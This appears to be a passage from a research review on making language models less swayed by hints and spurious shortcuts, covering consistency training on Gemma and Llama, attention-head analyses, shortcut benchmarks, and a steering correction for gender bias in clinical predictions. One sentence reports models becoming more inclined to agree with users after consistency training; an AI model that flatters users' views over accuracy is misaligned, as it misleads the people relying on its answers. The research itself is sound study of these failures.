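Researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions with a hint at the start. All four versions of the training made the models follow wrong hints of this type less often. On Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters of the effect, and the other two removed about half. The improvement carried over less well to other kinds of hint.

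Training also made the models less likely to follow correct hints. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a hint, then added a hint that named either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both far less often, and the drop for right hints minus the drop for wrong hints was between −2 and +7 percentage points.

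The training data partly explain this. The hint was right in only 239 of the 1,213 questions, or 20%, compared with the 25% expected from picking one of four options at random, so ignoring it was a sensible thing to learn. But two kinds of BCT training target that took the hint's correctness into account did not solve the problem. They mostly weakened the whole effect instead of preserving the response to right hints.

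The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. When Gupta and colleagues moved it from the start to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence in either model. RMCT on Llama depended on position the least. Placing training hints at four positions made BCT also work on hints at the end, but on Llama this halved its effect on hints at the start.

After consistency training, the models still used the same internal route from hint to answer. A few attention heads were already known to carry hints. Resetting these heads to the values they had without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by hints, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Consistency training seems to have weakened the influence of hints without teaching the models to judge them. The experiments cover only two fairly small models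 that answered with a single letter, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

Other trials have had mixed results. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made models that already tended to agree with users agree even more. They also cite Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained models with hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers regardless of the hint. These models still performed well when the hint was right, which suggests that rewarding correctness is more promising than rewarding consistency.

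Varied training examples may also help. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected many kinds of shortcut in images, and the best existing vision-language model scored only 37.9% on them. Prompting did not correct the problem. Fine-tuning on a variety of shortcuts improved performance on shortcuts the models had not seen, but worsened it somewhat on images without a shortcut.

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, split a prediction into two steps: estimating the events in a question and intervening on them. Models of about 3 billion parameters trained this way on 100 examples beat both models given ordinary fine-tuning and larger models on CLADDER and on a test of logical reasoning. Clarke and colleagues later showed that surface features are enough to answer most of CLADDER's questions, so the result on that benchmark should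 be treated with caution.

### Correcting predictions without retraining

A hospital that uses a language model may be unable to retrain it or to build counterfactual examples from patient records. For such cases, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, propose a correction that doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant to the diagnosis. Changing a single word for the patient's gender changed the answer in 9.7% of cases for gout, the lowest rate, and 53.5% for hypertension, the highest.

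The method applies the model's final word-prediction step to its internal state at every layer. This gives a margin m for each layer, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The method then compares the margin at an early layer, m_early, with the margin at the last layer, m_last:

- If the two have different signs, it leaves the answer alone (e = 0).
- If they agree and |m_last| − |m_early| > τ, it reinforces the early preference (e = m_early).
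- If they agree but the margin has not grown that much, it opposes an early "yes" (e = −m_early) and leaves an early "no" alone (e = 0).

It then adds 2αe to the answer's margin, where α sets the strength of the correction. When α and τ are both 0.5, an early margin of 2 that grows to 5 produces a correction of 2 towards "yes". An early margin of 3 that ends at 2.8 produces a correction of 3 towards "no", which is enough to reverse the answer.

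This corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Because correct answers were much more common, there were about two corrections for every new error, and accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. The share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but it rose by more than three percentage points for venous insufficiency and high triglycerides.

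Simpler corrections did worse. Instructions to rely on clinical findings or to be objective spoiled more answers than they fixed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning fixed 35.7% of the errors but spoiled 47.5% of the correct answers, although some of the spoiled answers may be responses without a usable answer, which Sakib and colleagues counted as wrong. Shifting every answer by the same amount also did more harm than good at every strength they tried.

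The selective correction mostly fixed errors linked to gender. It fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender word changed and 4.9% of those that remained. In a second set of notes, removing mentions of alcohol and smoking changed the model's answer about drug use 31.7% of the time without the correction and 16.8% with it. Sakib and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on English biomedical text. The method needs a fixed set of possible answers, and a hospital would need some labelled cases to choose α and τ.
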